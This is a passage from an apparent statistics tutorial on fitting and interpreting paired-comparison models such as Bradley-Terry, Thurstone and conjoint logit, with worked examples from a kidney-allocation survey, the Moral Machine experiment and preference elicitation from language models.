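Some researchers also rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. Licht and colleagues write that such rescaling does not change the fitted probabilities, but this is true only if the reader knows the scale factor. Suppose two items have scores that differ by 6, so the model predicts that the better one wins 99.8% of the time. If rescaling shrinks the difference to 1, a reader who treats it as a difference in log-odds will predict 73%.

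If a Thurstone model gives each item its own amount of noise, the researcher has to fix the unit of the scores as well as their zero point, because doubling every score and every standard deviation does not change the choice probabilities.

### Connected comparisons and runaway scores

Finite scores also require that, however we divide the items into two groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other. L. R. Ford stated this condition in 1957, and Hamilton and colleagues quote it. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every choice, we must be able to follow the arrows from any item to any other.

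A survey violates this condition if, for example, judges compare children only with children and adults only with adults. Their answers can be used to estimate the score gaps within each group but not the gap between a child and an adult, because adding 10 to every child's score would fit the answers equally well.

The condition also fails if judges compare the groups but always choose the same group. Suppose every judge picks every child over every adult. Any finite distance between the groups leaves the adults some chance of winning, so a larger distance would make the observed answers more probable. The distance that maximises L is therefore infinite, although the gaps among the children and among the adults may still be finite. Statisticians call this separation. A single item can cause it by always winning or always losing, as murder might in a survey about the seriousness of crimes.

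If one item beats another 10 times out of 10, the probability of that result is 62% with a score gap of 3, 94% with a gap of 5 and 99.95% with a gap of 10. A fitting program usually keeps widening the gap until the improvement is too small to register, then prints the large score it has reached, often with an enormous standard error. The printed score therefore depends on the stopping rule. A third item often solves the problem. If it sometimes beats the unbeaten item and sometimes loses to the other one, the chain of comparisons makes the estimated gap finite.

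### Penalties and priors

When no such chain exists, researchers can add a penalty for large scores. They commonly subtract s²/(2σ²) from L for each item, where s is the item's score and σ is a number they choose. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any answers, that the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which Bayesian statisticians call a prior. Raising an unbeaten item's score from 10 to 20 barely increases the likelihood but greatly increases the penalty, so the estimate stays finite.

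Licht and colleagues also mention bias-reduced methods. With only two items, these amount to adding half a win to each item's count. The table shows the score gap each method gives for two items compared only with each other.

| Method | 9 wins out of 10 | 10 out of 10 | 100 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior with σ = 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Prior with σ = 3 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Prior with σ = 10 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
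| Half a win added to each side | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| No penalty | 2.2 | infinite | infinite |

With a single win for the weaker item, the estimated gap stays between 1.5 and 2.2 under every method. Without that win, the estimate nearly triples as σ goes from 1 to 10, and it would keep growing with a wider prior. Ten wins out of ten give a lower limit of about 1.1 for the true gap, since a smaller gap would produce them less than 5% of the time, but they give no upper limit. For an unbeaten item, reporting the lower limit or the win count would be more informative than reporting a penalised score whose size comes largely from σ.

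Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian paired comparison with the bpcs package*, explain that the choice of σ depends on what the researcher expects. A small σ is appropriate if the researcher believes that the items are close and judges will often disagree, while a large one allows for near-unanimous choices. Because the prior has a mean of 0, it also fixes the location of the scores, so the researcher no longer needs a reference item. But if σ is very large, the prior constrains the location only weakly, and the program may have difficulty reaching a stable answer.

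Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, prove that a normal prior always yields one finite set of scores, whatever the pattern of wins. They also prove that winning more never lowers an item's score and that one new comparison can shift the scores by only a limited amount. They had in mind websites where people click the wrong button, but limiting these shifts is also useful in surveys where participants sometimes misread a question. Their bound on an item's score grows with the variance of the prior and the number of other items it is compared with. A rarely compared item therefore stays closer to 0 than a frequently compared one with an equally good record, as the last two columns of wins in the table show.

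### A term for position on the page

Judges may favour the item they see first. If the researcher lists the items in each row in the order in which they appeared on the page, the intercept becomes useful, because it measures this advantage:

log-odds of choosing the first item = position term + s(first) − s(second)

Sports statisticians model home advantage the same way. *EM algorithms for permutation models* (Csiszár, 2010) gives their version, which multiplies the home team's worth by a factor. A factor of 1.5 corresponds to a position term of 0.41, so the first of two equally valued items would win 60% of the time.

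This works only if the survey varies the order. If a always appears above b and c, and b always appears above c, the researcher can't tell a position effect from a failure of the three gaps to add up. The intercept of −0.09 was meaningless for this reason.

Many researchers leave out the position term, show each pair equally often in both orders and pool the answers. This keeps position from favoring either item, but it shrinks the gaps between scores. If two items have a true gap of 1 and the position term is 2, the higher-scoring item wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. It wins 61% of the pooled comparisons, which implies a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. With a position term of 0.2, the implied gap would be 0.99, so the distortion matters only when judges respond strongly to position.

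Language models often let an option's label or position affect their choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two states of the world they would prefer. For certain pairs, some models consistently answered "A", or consistently "B", in whichever order the options appeared. The researchers averaged the answers over both orders, which turns such a pair into an even split, because they interpreted this pattern as indifference.

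A language model may also be biased towards a label, such as "1", wherever it appears. Licht and colleagues therefore presented each pair of texts in four versions, swapping the order, the labels, both or neither. In their worked example, the probability that the model chose a given text was 0.996 in the original version, 0.301 with only the labels swapped, and 0.803 and 0.651 in the other two. The average was 0.688, which is a log-odds of 0.8. Using only the original version would have given a log-odds of 5.5.

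### Ties and answers that cannot be used

If a survey allows ties, the analyst needs a rule for scoring them. Counting a tie as half a vote for each item is simple, but McElfresh and colleagues found that this did not reproduce the choices people made when they had no coin-flip option. Dropping ties discards the evidence that judges found the pair hard to choose between.

The Davidson model, which Mattos and Ramos describe, treats a tie as a third possible outcome. The probabilities of choosing i, choosing j and declaring a tie are in proportion to

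e^s(i), e^s(j) and e^(ν + [s(i) + s(j)]/2)

where ν sets how common ties are in general. If ν is 0, two equally valued items tie a third of the time. The share falls to 24% when the scores lie 2 apart and to 12% when they lie 4 apart. Csiszár gives an older alternative by Rao and Kupper, in which the probability that i wins is w(i) / (w(i) + θw(j)) for some θ above 1. A judge then declares a tie whenever the perceived difference in value is smaller than log θ.

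Both models assume that ties are most common between items with similar scores. This is reasonable for a judge who declares a tie when they cannot see a difference, but not for someone who refuses to choose between two children however much the rest of their profiles differ.

Language models also sometimes refuse to answer or write a paragraph that names neither option. Researchers commonly drop these responses or count each as half a vote for each option, and this choice can matter more than any refinement of the statistical model. Suppose a language model picks option a in 4 of 10 trials and gives no usable answer in the other 6. If the 6 are dropped, every remaining vote is for a and the estimated gap between the scores is infinite. With half-votes, a's share is 70% and the gap is 0.85. Dropping responses is harmless only if the missing answers would have resembled the others, and there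 is no reason to assume this when a model refuses mainly on questions that mention race or religion. Researchers should at least report the number of unusable answers for each item and fit the data both ways.

### Graded comparisons

Some surveys ask how much better one item is, for example with a slider that runs from one item to the other. Fageot and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model to such answers. The researcher first specifies f(r), the probability of each answer r when two items are equally good. The model then makes the probability of answer r proportional to

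f(r) × e^(r × gap)

A larger gap between two items' scores shifts the answers towards the better item's end of the slider. If the only possible answers are +½ and −½, and both are equally likely when the scores are equal, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Adding a middle answer of 0 gives the Davidson model, which allows ties.

Graded answers record how strongly a judge prefers one option to another, which forced choices do not. If a judge always prefers a to b, but only slightly, the estimated gap between their scores is finite because the answers stay away from the end of the slider. The researcher no longer has to infer the size of the gap from inconsistent choices. However, judges may use the slider differently, which is also a problem with ratings. Tournesol, a platform that asks volunteers which of two videos it should recommend more often, uses a model from this family.

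### Repeated answers from one judge

The standard errors of 0.17 and 0.18 assume that all 300 answers are independent. That would be reasonable if 300 people had answered one question each. If ten people had answered each question ten times, the scores would be the same but much less certain, because someone who chooses a once will probably choose it again.

Statisticians measure this tendency with the correlation between a judge's repeated answers. With a correlation of 0.5 and ten repeats, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as the simple formula gives. The standard error for b rises from 0.17 to 0.40, and the gap of 0.35 between b and c could easily be due to chance.

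Researchers can correct for this with clustered standard errors. For each judge, they add up the differences between actual and predicted wins for every item, then calculate the uncertainty from how much these sums vary between judges. They can also draw judges at random with replacement, keeping each judge's choices together, then refit the model to each new sample and measure how much the scores vary. Neither method changes the original scores. Mattos and Ramos instead describe a random-effects model, in which each judge has personal scores that vary around the group's average, and the program estimates both the average and the amount of variation.

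When a language model is the judge, researchers usually get repeated answers by sending the same prompt many times. Mazeika and colleagues mostly sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, the usual value for the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Scores fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, and the number of repeats had more effect. Repeating a prompt gives a more precise estimate of how the model responds to that wording, but doesn't test whether another wording would change the answer. A researcher who wants the standard errors to include both sources of variation needs several wordings and should treat the answers to each wording as a cluster.

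### Choosing which pairs to ask

The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to choose between descriptions of how an AI system might teach, two at a time. The 144 descriptions make 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. Autenrieth asked about each pair ten times, five in each order, or 102,960 questions in total.

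Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the model's preference within a single pair. If the model is evenly split, the observed share has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Each scenario's score rests on far more evidence, because the scenario appears in 143 pairs and therefore in 1,430 answers. Asking about all pairs also gives every scenario the same set of opponents and provides many closed loops of pairs to check for inconsistency.

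Human judges could not compare all 10,296 pairs alone. In the kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues, people took an average of seven minutes to judge 28 pairs, or 15 seconds per pair. At that pace, one pass through all the pairs would take 43 hours. The workload grows quickly even for language models. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues studied make 124,750 pairs, or about 1.25 million questions if each pair is repeated ten times.

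A small random selection of pairs is often enough. One data set that Licht and colleagues analyse contains 3,499 statements from US Congress hearings, which crowd workers compared for how much the speaker was grandstanding. The workers judged 38,348 of about 6.1 million possible pairs, or about 0.6%, and each statement appeared in about 22 comparisons on average. These comparisons still linked all the statements in a single network, and at least 17 statements would have to be removed to split it.

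Mazeika and colleagues chose pairs adaptively, using the answers so far to decide what to ask next:

1. Pick random pairs so that every outcome takes part in the same number of comparisons, ask the model about them and fit a Thurstone model.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, find those whose fitted scores are close together and whose outcomes have so far taken part in few comparisons.
3. Ask about a random batch of these pairs, relaxing the two criteria or adding random pairs if there are too few.
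4. Refit the model and return to step 2.

They report that favouring close pairs and rarely compared outcomes predicted choices more accurately than selecting pairs at random, with the same number of questions. The advantage of close pairs follows from the formula for standard errors. An answer about an evenly matched pair adds 0.25 to the sharpness of the peak, while one about a pair split 95 to 5 adds 0.05, so it takes about five lopsided answers to learn as much about the gap. Favouring rarely compared outcomes prevents a few of them from having very uncertain scores.

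But close pairs are less useful for estimating large gaps. Suppose a researcher asks 300 questions about the three kidney patients, 150 on a and b and 150 on b and c, leaving out the widest pair. The standard errors of the two short gaps barely change, from 0.171 to 0.169 and from 0.169 to 0.165. The standard error of the gap between a and c rises from 0.18 to 0.24, because it now combines the errors of both short gaps. An adaptive survey with hundreds of items may have many such gaps between its best and worst outcomes, so it can rank neighbours well but still estimate the distance between the extremes imprecisely.

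Skipping wide pairs also leaves fewer loops of comparisons (A with B, B with C, C with A) in which the answers could contradict the model. Mazeika and colleagues mention an optional last step that goes further. Where the fitted model predicts a choice with enough confidence, the researcher may add that prediction to the data as if the judge had made the choice, and then refit. The added rows contain no new information about the judge, so treating them as answers when calculating standard errors or measures of fit will make the scores look better supported than they are.

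## Using differences in features as predictors

A separate score for every item can't help with items that no judge has seen. A kidney exchange deals with patients of every age and medical history, and no survey could include them all. Researchers therefore often estimate how much each feature counts and add up the features to get an item's score:

s(i) = β₁x₁(i) + β₂x₂(i) + …

Here x₁(i) is the value of the first feature in item i, such as the patient's age, and β₁ is its coefficient. The log-odds of choosing a over b still equal the gap between their scores, so

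log-odds of a over b = β₁[x₁(a) − x₁(b)] + β₂[x₂(a) − x₂(b)] + …

The feature differences in brackets are the only predictors in the regression. This is McFadden's conditional logit with two options. To fit it, the researcher replaces the item columns of +1, −1 and 0 with one column of differences per feature, then runs a logistic regression without an intercept, as before. At the best fit, the model matches the total of each feature among the chosen items, though it may not match each item's number of wins. For example, if the researcher codes cancer as 1 and its absence as 0, the model predicts exactly as many choices of patients with cancer as the judges made.

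### What cancels and what carries over

If two patients are the same age, the age difference is zero and the judge's answer contains no direct information about the age coefficient. If every question pairs patients of equal age, the coefficient can't be estimated. The judge's characteristics cancel in the same way, because they are the same for both patients. To find out whether older judges care less about a patient's age, a researcher has to multiply the age difference by the judge's age and add the result as another predictor.

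Ten features with two values each make 1,024 possible items, but the model needs only ten coefficients to score them all. Once a researcher has estimated these coefficients, scoring a new combination of the same features takes only addition. But the model has no coefficient for a feature that the survey never varied. If the survey didn't mention children, for example, the model gives the same score to a patient with three children and an otherwise identical patient with none.

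Estimating a score for a feature value that the survey didn't include also requires an assumption. If a survey compares only 30-year-olds with 70-year-olds, a steady decline in score between those ages fits the data as well as a sudden drop at 65. To score a 50-year-old, the researcher has to assume a shape for the curve.

### The kidney survey

Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people online to name four features that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. The counts for and against were 80 to 10 for age, 53 to 5 for health problems that people generally see as under a patient's control, 44 to 9 for other health problems, and 18 to 5 for the next category, dependents. Freedman and colleagues kept the top three categories. They acknowledge that the instructions mentioned age as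 an example, which probably raised its count, and that people might have endorsed other features, such as a criminal record, if asked about them directly.

They then gave each feature the two values that separate W.A. from R.F. in the sample question: age 30 or 70, one drink a month or five a day, and either no other serious illness or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight profiles and 28 pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair in random order, which produced 8,092 choices. Half of the people saw the two patients in each pair in the reverse order.

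The researchers fitted the data twice. The direct fit gave each profile its own score. The feature-based fit scored each profile as a weighted sum of the three features plus a random error term. The error term accounts for whatever the features fail to capture about a profile, which affects every comparison involving that profile. The table shows the worths from both fits, with the feature-based worths given both as published and in a corrected order.

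| Profile | Age, drinking, other health | Share of choices won | Direct worth | Feature-based, as published | Feature-based, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, rare, healthy | 94.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 30, rare, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 30, frequent, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 70, rare, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 30, frequent, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
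| 7 | 70, rare, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 70, frequent, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 70, frequent, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The published column appears to be in the wrong order. Adding latent scores is the same as multiplying worths, so the worth of the 30-year-old who drinks frequently and has had cancer should be the product of the worths for each drawback alone, which is 0.1318 × 0.2911, or 0.0384. The published table lists 0.0890 for this patient and puts 0.0384 beside a 70-year-old with neither drawback. If we assume that the column lists profiles 1 to 8 in numerical order, while the rows run from the most to the least popular, every product is correct. The 2018 conference version by Freedman and colleagues has the column in the same order.

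Taken at face value, the published column implies that skin cancer in remission counted more heavily against a patient than frequent drinking. The researchers concluded the opposite from the shares in the third column. The error did not affect their simulations, which used the direct worths.

In the corrected order, the logarithms of the single-drawback worths give the three coefficients: −2.42 for being 70, −2.03 for frequent drinking and −1.23 for cancer. A few pairs show how they work:

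| First patient | Second patient | Age difference | Drinking difference | Cancer difference | Log-odds | Share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rare, healthy | 70, frequent, cancer | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5.68 | 99.7% |
| 30, frequent, cancer | 70, frequent, healthy | −1 | 0 | +1 | 1.18 | 77% |
| 30, rare, cancer | 30, frequent, healthy | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 30, frequent, cancer | 70, rare, healthy | −1 | +1 | +1 | −0.84 | 30% |

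The size of a coefficient depends on the values the researcher chose to compare, so age having the largest coefficient does not mean that age matters most to these judges. The age coefficient covers a gap of 40 years. If scores fall steadily with age, a survey of 30- and 50-year-olds would have produced a coefficient of about −1.21, much smaller in magnitude than the one for drinking. Freedman and colleagues similarly warn that the greater weight on drinking than on their other health feature might not extend to other examples of controllable and uncontrollable health problems.

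### What a simple sum misses

We can use the direct scores to check whether each drawback lowers a patient's latent score by the same amount, whatever else is true of the patient. The table shows how much the score falls when a patient gains one more drawback.

| Drawback added | To a patient with no others | To a patient with one other | To a patient with both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being 70 | 2.66 | 2.21 or 2.28 | 2.56 |
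| Frequent drinking | 2.27 | 1.82 or 1.89 | 2.16 |
| Cancer | 1.44 | 1.06 or 1.07 | 1.41 |

If the sum were exactly right, the numbers in each row would be equal, but each drawback lowers a patient's score by about 0.4 less when the patient already has exactly one other. The feature-based coefficients are close to the row averages, which is further evidence for the corrected order, but they understate the gaps between the best patient and the next three and between the worst patient and the rest.

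The pattern may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the judges' values. Profile 1 is at least as good as every other profile in all three respects, and profile 8 is at least as bad as every other profile. A judge who sees either of them never has to weigh an advantage against a drawback. The other six profiles form 15 pairs, and 9 of these require a trade-off. People probably choose more consistently when there is no trade-off, and the model places profiles further apart when choices between them are more consistent.

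The errors have little effect on predicted choices. Both fits rank the profiles in the same order, and their predictions never differ by more than four percentage points. They differ most for the choice between the 70-year-old with no other drawbacks and the 30-year-old with both. The older patient's predicted share of the choices is 66% under the direct scores and 70% under the sum. With 289 answers per pair, that difference is less than one and a half standard errors, although the same pattern recurs in all three rows of the table.

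### How Freedman and colleagues used the worths

Freedman and colleagues warned against treating the top patient as four times as important as the runner-up, and the profiles show why. The two patients differ only in that one has had skin cancer. Someone who thinks this barely matters still has no reason to prefer that patient, so a large majority can choose the other one even if their concern is mild.

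Survey participants also never had to choose between different numbers of patients, such as two with profile 1 and three with profile 2. The researchers considered it inappropriate to use the worths for such decisions, so their matching program used them only to break ties, choosing the set of transplants with the highest total worth.

They ran 20 simulations of five years each. The program matched about 62% of patient-donor pairs with or without the worths, but using them changed who received a kidney. With the worths, patients with profile 1 were nearly twice as likely to find a match as those with profile 8. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. There were usually enough matching opportunities for all the other pairs.

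Nearly equal, evenly spaced numbers produced almost the same matches as the worths, but this was not guaranteed. Suppose the program must choose between saving patients 1 and 8 and saving two patients with profile 3. The first pair has the higher total under the original worths (1.003 to 0.472), but the second has the higher total under the evenly spaced numbers (1.998 to 1.993). The simulations suggest that such conflicts seldom decide a match, at least in a pool like the simulated one. The sizes of the gaps between scores could matter a great deal in an application that chooses between one high-scoring patient and several lower-scoring ones.

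Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their numbers in a real exchange. Their participants were online workers, who may not represent the public. A real policy would also need to consider more than two ages and include input from patients, donors and surgeons. They wanted whoever makes these judgments to be able to consult experts on questions such as the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Freedman later refitted the feature-based model with coefficients that vary from person to person.

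### Features that judges fill in for themselves

The profiles did not say how likely a patient's skin cancer was to return, so each judge had to guess. The cancer coefficient therefore combines how much judges care about a patient's chances of survival with how much they think a past skin cancer reduces those chances. A judge who learned that the cancer was almost certainly cured might stop counting it against a patient, even though their values had not changed.

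Age has the same problem. A 30-year-old will probably live longer with a new kidney than a 70-year-old, and some judges may care only about those extra years. If the younger patient stands to gain k more years and each year adds γ to the score, then

age coefficient = effect of age itself − γk

Suppose judges expect the younger patient to gain 25 more years than the 70-year-old, and value each year at 0.08 points. Those years would account for 2.0 of the 2.42 points that the 70-year-old loses, leaving 0.42 for age itself. If judges valued each year at 0.1 points, the extra years would account for 2.5 points, so judges would slightly favour the older patient when both had the same number of years to gain. We can't tell from the survey whether either case holds or judges simply prefer younger people.

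Random assignment of features does not solve this problem. It ensures that age is unrelated to the other features in the profile, but judges can still associate age with something the profile doesn't mention. One remedy is to state the expected years of life in every profile and vary them separately from age. This works only if judges believe the profiles, and a 70-year-old who stands to gain 40 years would be hard to believe.

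Leaving out a sensitive feature has similar limits. Most people in the first kidney survey did not consider race an acceptable basis for priority, so Freedman and colleagues left it out of the profiles, and the model could not learn to use it directly. They caution that subtler bias is still possible, for example if judges associate another feature with race.

### Features missing from the model

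A researcher may also leave out a feature that the judges saw. If the omitted feature is correlated with one in the model, the coefficient for the feature in the model will include part of the omitted feature's effect. In a survey where older patients usually drink less, a model without drinking would understate how much being old counts against a patient, because the older patients' lighter drinking would partly make up for their age.

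In logistic regression, leaving out a feature distorts the other coefficients even when it is unrelated to the other features. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old have the same cancer status, and a coin toss for each decides whether they drink frequently or rarely. Using the kidney coefficients, the younger patient wins 99% of the choices when only the older one drinks frequently, 92% when their drinking is the same, and 60% when only the younger one drinks frequently. The average is 86%, from which a researcher who ignored drinking would estimate an age coefficient of size 1.78 instead of 2.42. The judges' attitude to age hasn't changed, but the model now treats their reactions to drinking as noise, which shrinks every coefficient. So coefficients from two studies are hard to compare unless both models include the same features.

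Including both features helps only if they vary separately. If every 70-year-old in a survey drank frequently and every 30-year-old drank rarely, the data would determine the sum of the two coefficients, −4.45, but not each coefficient separately. When the two feature differences are strongly but not perfectly correlated, each coefficient can be estimated, but imprecisely. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is roughly 2.3 times as large as it would be with no correlation. The kidney survey avoids this problem because its eight profiles contain each combination of the three features once.

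### Interactions

A judge may blame a young patient for heavy drinking but not an old one. The effect of one feature then depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. To include it, the researcher multiplies the two features for each patient and subtracts one patient's product from the other's. Imai (2020) writes forced choices in this form in *Conjoint Controversy*, a set of lecture slides on surveys that vary many features at once.

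Multiplying the two feature differences instead would be a mistake, because swapping two patients must reverse the sign of the log-odds, and the product keeps the same sign. If the first patient is younger and drinks less, the differences are −1 and −1, and their product is +1. Swapping the patients makes the differences +1 and +1, and the product is still +1. This predictor would therefore measure something closer to an effect of position on the page.

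A model with all the interactions among the kidney survey's three features would reproduce the eight direct scores exactly, because it would have seven coefficients for the seven gaps between them. But the number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of features. Nine features with two values each have 36 two-way interactions and 84 three-way interactions. Imai suggests that researchers with typical sample sizes can ignore interactions among three or more features, and recommends methods that penalise large coefficients to keep the remaining estimates stable.

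The kidney scores are an exception to this rule. Among patients without cancer, being 70 and drinking frequently together lower the score by 0.45 less than the sum of their separate effects. Among patients with cancer, they lower it by 0.27 more than that sum. These two interactions nearly cancel, leaving an average of 0.09, and the interactions for the other two pairs of features cancel almost completely. A model with only two-way interactions would therefore miss nearly all of the departure from a simple sum. This matters little here because the departure is small, but a near-zero two-way interaction is not evidence that two features act independently in every group.

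### Counting lives

Many moral surveys ask judges to choose between groups of different sizes. The researcher then has to decide how to enter the number of lives. With linear coding, the predictor is the difference between the two numbers, so the fifth life adds as much to the score as the second. With logarithmic coding, it is the difference between their logarithms, which depends on the ratio of the numbers. Suppose judges save two people rather than one 80% of the time, and nothing else differs between the groups. The two codings then make the following predictions:

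| Choice | Linear coding | Logarithmic coding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives or 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 lives or 4 | 80% | 61% |
| 5 lives or 1 | 99.6% | 96% |
| 100 lives or 99 | 80% | 50.5% |
| 200 lives or 100 | almost 100% | 80% |

A survey that only compares two lives with one can't show which coding of group size is right, even though the codings give very different predictions for other group sizes. The researcher needs pairs with the same difference but different starting numbers, such as 2 against 1 and 5 against 4. With enough data, it is safer to give each group size its own coefficient and estimate from the choices how value changes with group size.

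The logarithmic prediction of 50.5% also does not mean that judges would be indifferent to the hundredth life. Someone who always saves the larger group would choose 100 over 99 every time, and neither coding fits this rule unless its coefficient is enormous. The logarithm of zero is undefined, which is a problem when the survey counts children and adults separately and some groups contain no children. Researchers often add 1 before taking the logarithm, which changes the curve most for the smallest groups. The choice of coding later determines how many lives of one kind are equivalent to one life of another in the model.

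### Average effects in the Moral Machine

Many studies of moral choices report average effects on probability instead of coefficients. In the largest, *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups of one to five characters it should spare.

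The site presented dilemmas in sessions of 13. One was entirely random, and the other 12 consisted of two on each of six features: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. For each of these 12, the site also randomly varied which group the car would spare if it stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

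For each feature, Awad and colleagues report an average marginal component effect. This is the probability of sparing characters who have the feature minus the probability of sparing those who don't, averaged over everything else that varied. The effect for age is 0.49 in favour of the young. If every choice used to estimate it was between a younger and an older group, judges spared the younger one about 75% of the time. The strongest effects favoured humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

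Average effects have a clear advantage over coefficients because they don't require a noise curve, an additive score or a decision about interactions. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, in which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the measure in 2014, shows that researchers can estimate it from fully randomised surveys without assuming a particular formula for how people choose. Awad and colleagues could also report separate effects for one, two, three and four extra characters without choosing between linear and logarithmic coding. However, the effect of one extra character still averages over choices as different as 2 against 1 and 5 against 4.

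The disadvantage is that the result depends on the mix of scenarios. The table shows how strongly, using the kidney coefficients. The age coefficient is always −2.42, and only the other differences between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old change.

| Other differences between the patients | Share choosing the younger patient | Effect of being younger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.84 |
| Drinking and cancer assigned at random to each | 84% | 0.68 |
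| Only the younger patient drinks frequently | 60% | 0.19 |
| Only the younger patient drinks frequently and has had cancer | 30% | −0.40 |

The same judges with the same values could therefore produce an age effect anywhere from 0.84 to −0.40. Imai writes that the mix of profiles makes no difference if there are no interactions, which is true if interactions are measured in probabilities. But in a logistic model, even features that add up on the log-odds scale interact when measured in probabilities, because the curve flattens as the probability of choosing one option approaches 1.

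Imai advises researchers not to show every combination equally often without a justification. For the Moral Machine, there is no obvious alternative mix. Its website generated scenarios to test particular features, and nobody knows how often real cars will face such choices or who will be in the road. The figure of 0.49 describes the preference for younger characters in the website's dilemmas. In real accidents, younger pedestrians might more often be crossing illegally, for instance, so the average effect could be different even if people answered in the same way.

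Coefficients depend on the mix of pairs only if the model is wrong, because the fitted values are then a compromise across the particular pairs in the data. The clearest report would include both, along with the predicted choice for a few specific pairs.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the trolley-type dilemmas. They report that several studies with a revised format challenge the Moral Machine's conclusion. A visitor to the website who believes that a car should ignore age can't say so, because they have to pick one of the groups. Only a pattern of age-blind choices over many dilemmas would reveal their view. Randomising more features or using a better statistical model wouldn't address this objection.

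### Averages and majorities

It is also easy to read an average effect as a vote. If the effect favours the young, most people would seem to prefer sparing the young. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that this does not follow, and that the average can even point in the opposite direction from the majority. Imai reproduces an example of theirs with five voters and four candidates, who are male or female and Republican or Democrat:

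| Rank | Three voters | Two voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

Three of the five voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party, whichever party it is. Men also win three of the four possible contests between a man and a woman. Yet the average effect of being male is −1/15, so the usual reading would be that voters slightly prefer women.

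This happens because the two groups care about gender to different degrees. The three voters who prefer men care more about party, so a candidate's gender changes their vote only in some contests. For each of them, being male raises a candidate's chance of getting the vote by 1/3 on average. The other two voters rank both women above both men, so for each of them being male lowers that chance by 2/3 on average. The average effect across all five voters is (3 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3)/5 = −1/15.

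Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) reply in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* that the average effect is still useful because it measures how much a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, regardless of how much voters differ or how strongly they feel. Combining the direction and strength of people's preferences is also a recognised way to make group decisions. The Borda rule, for example, gives each option a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. In the example, the two female candidates earn a total of 16 points and the two male candidates earn 14.

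Imai thinks both sides' claims are true and that the dispute is about which quantity suits a given purpose. Researchers can instead estimate the fraction of people who prefer one value of a feature, but this requires a model of each person's preferences. They also have to decide whether "prefer" means choosing that value when everything else is equal or choosing it more often across all the scenarios, since the two definitions can give different fractions.

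In the Moral Machine data, a larger average effect is stronger evidence that most visitors share a preference. No one's personal average effect can exceed 1, so if every visitor counts equally, an average of 0.49 for sparing the young requires at least 49% of them to lean that way. A majority could lean the other way only if nearly half of all visitors spared the young every time and almost everyone else was close to indifferent, which is hard to believe. An average effect of 0.1 is much weaker evidence, because a tenth of the visitors could produce it even if everyone else were indifferent. This caution applies to the weaker preferences that Awad and colleagues found, such as those for sparing women and pedestrians.

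## Comparing and pooling the scores of different judges

If the age coefficient is −2 for one judge and −1 for another, age may matter twice as much to the first judge, or the first judge may simply answer more consistently. The same ambiguity affects comparisons between countries, political groups and language models.

### The noise scale

In a random utility model, the weight of a feature is the amount it adds to an item's perceived value. A logistic regression can't estimate this amount directly. Instead it estimates

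coefficient = weight / noise scale

where the noise scale is the spread of the random part of the judge's choices. Suppose two judges both give a weight of 1 to having a dependent child. One has a noise scale of 1 and picks a patient with a child over an otherwise identical patient 73% of the time. The other is answering in a hurry, has a noise scale of 2 and picks the same patient 62% of the time. Their coefficients are 1 and 0.5, although they value the child equally.

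More answers would make both coefficients more precise but wouldn't separate weight from noise. A third judge with a weight of 2 and a noise scale of 2 would have the same choice probabilities as the first. Fitting programs therefore set the noise scale to 1 for every judge.

Noise includes carelessness, the effects of omitted features and, when the judge is a group, disagreement among its members. For example, everyone in one group might give a feature a weight of 2, while in another group half the members give it 0 and half give it 4. The average weight is 2 in both groups. If each person has a noise scale of 1 and two patients differ only in this feature, the patient who scores higher on it is chosen 88% of the time in the first group and 74% in the second. The pooled coefficients are therefore 2 and 1.05.

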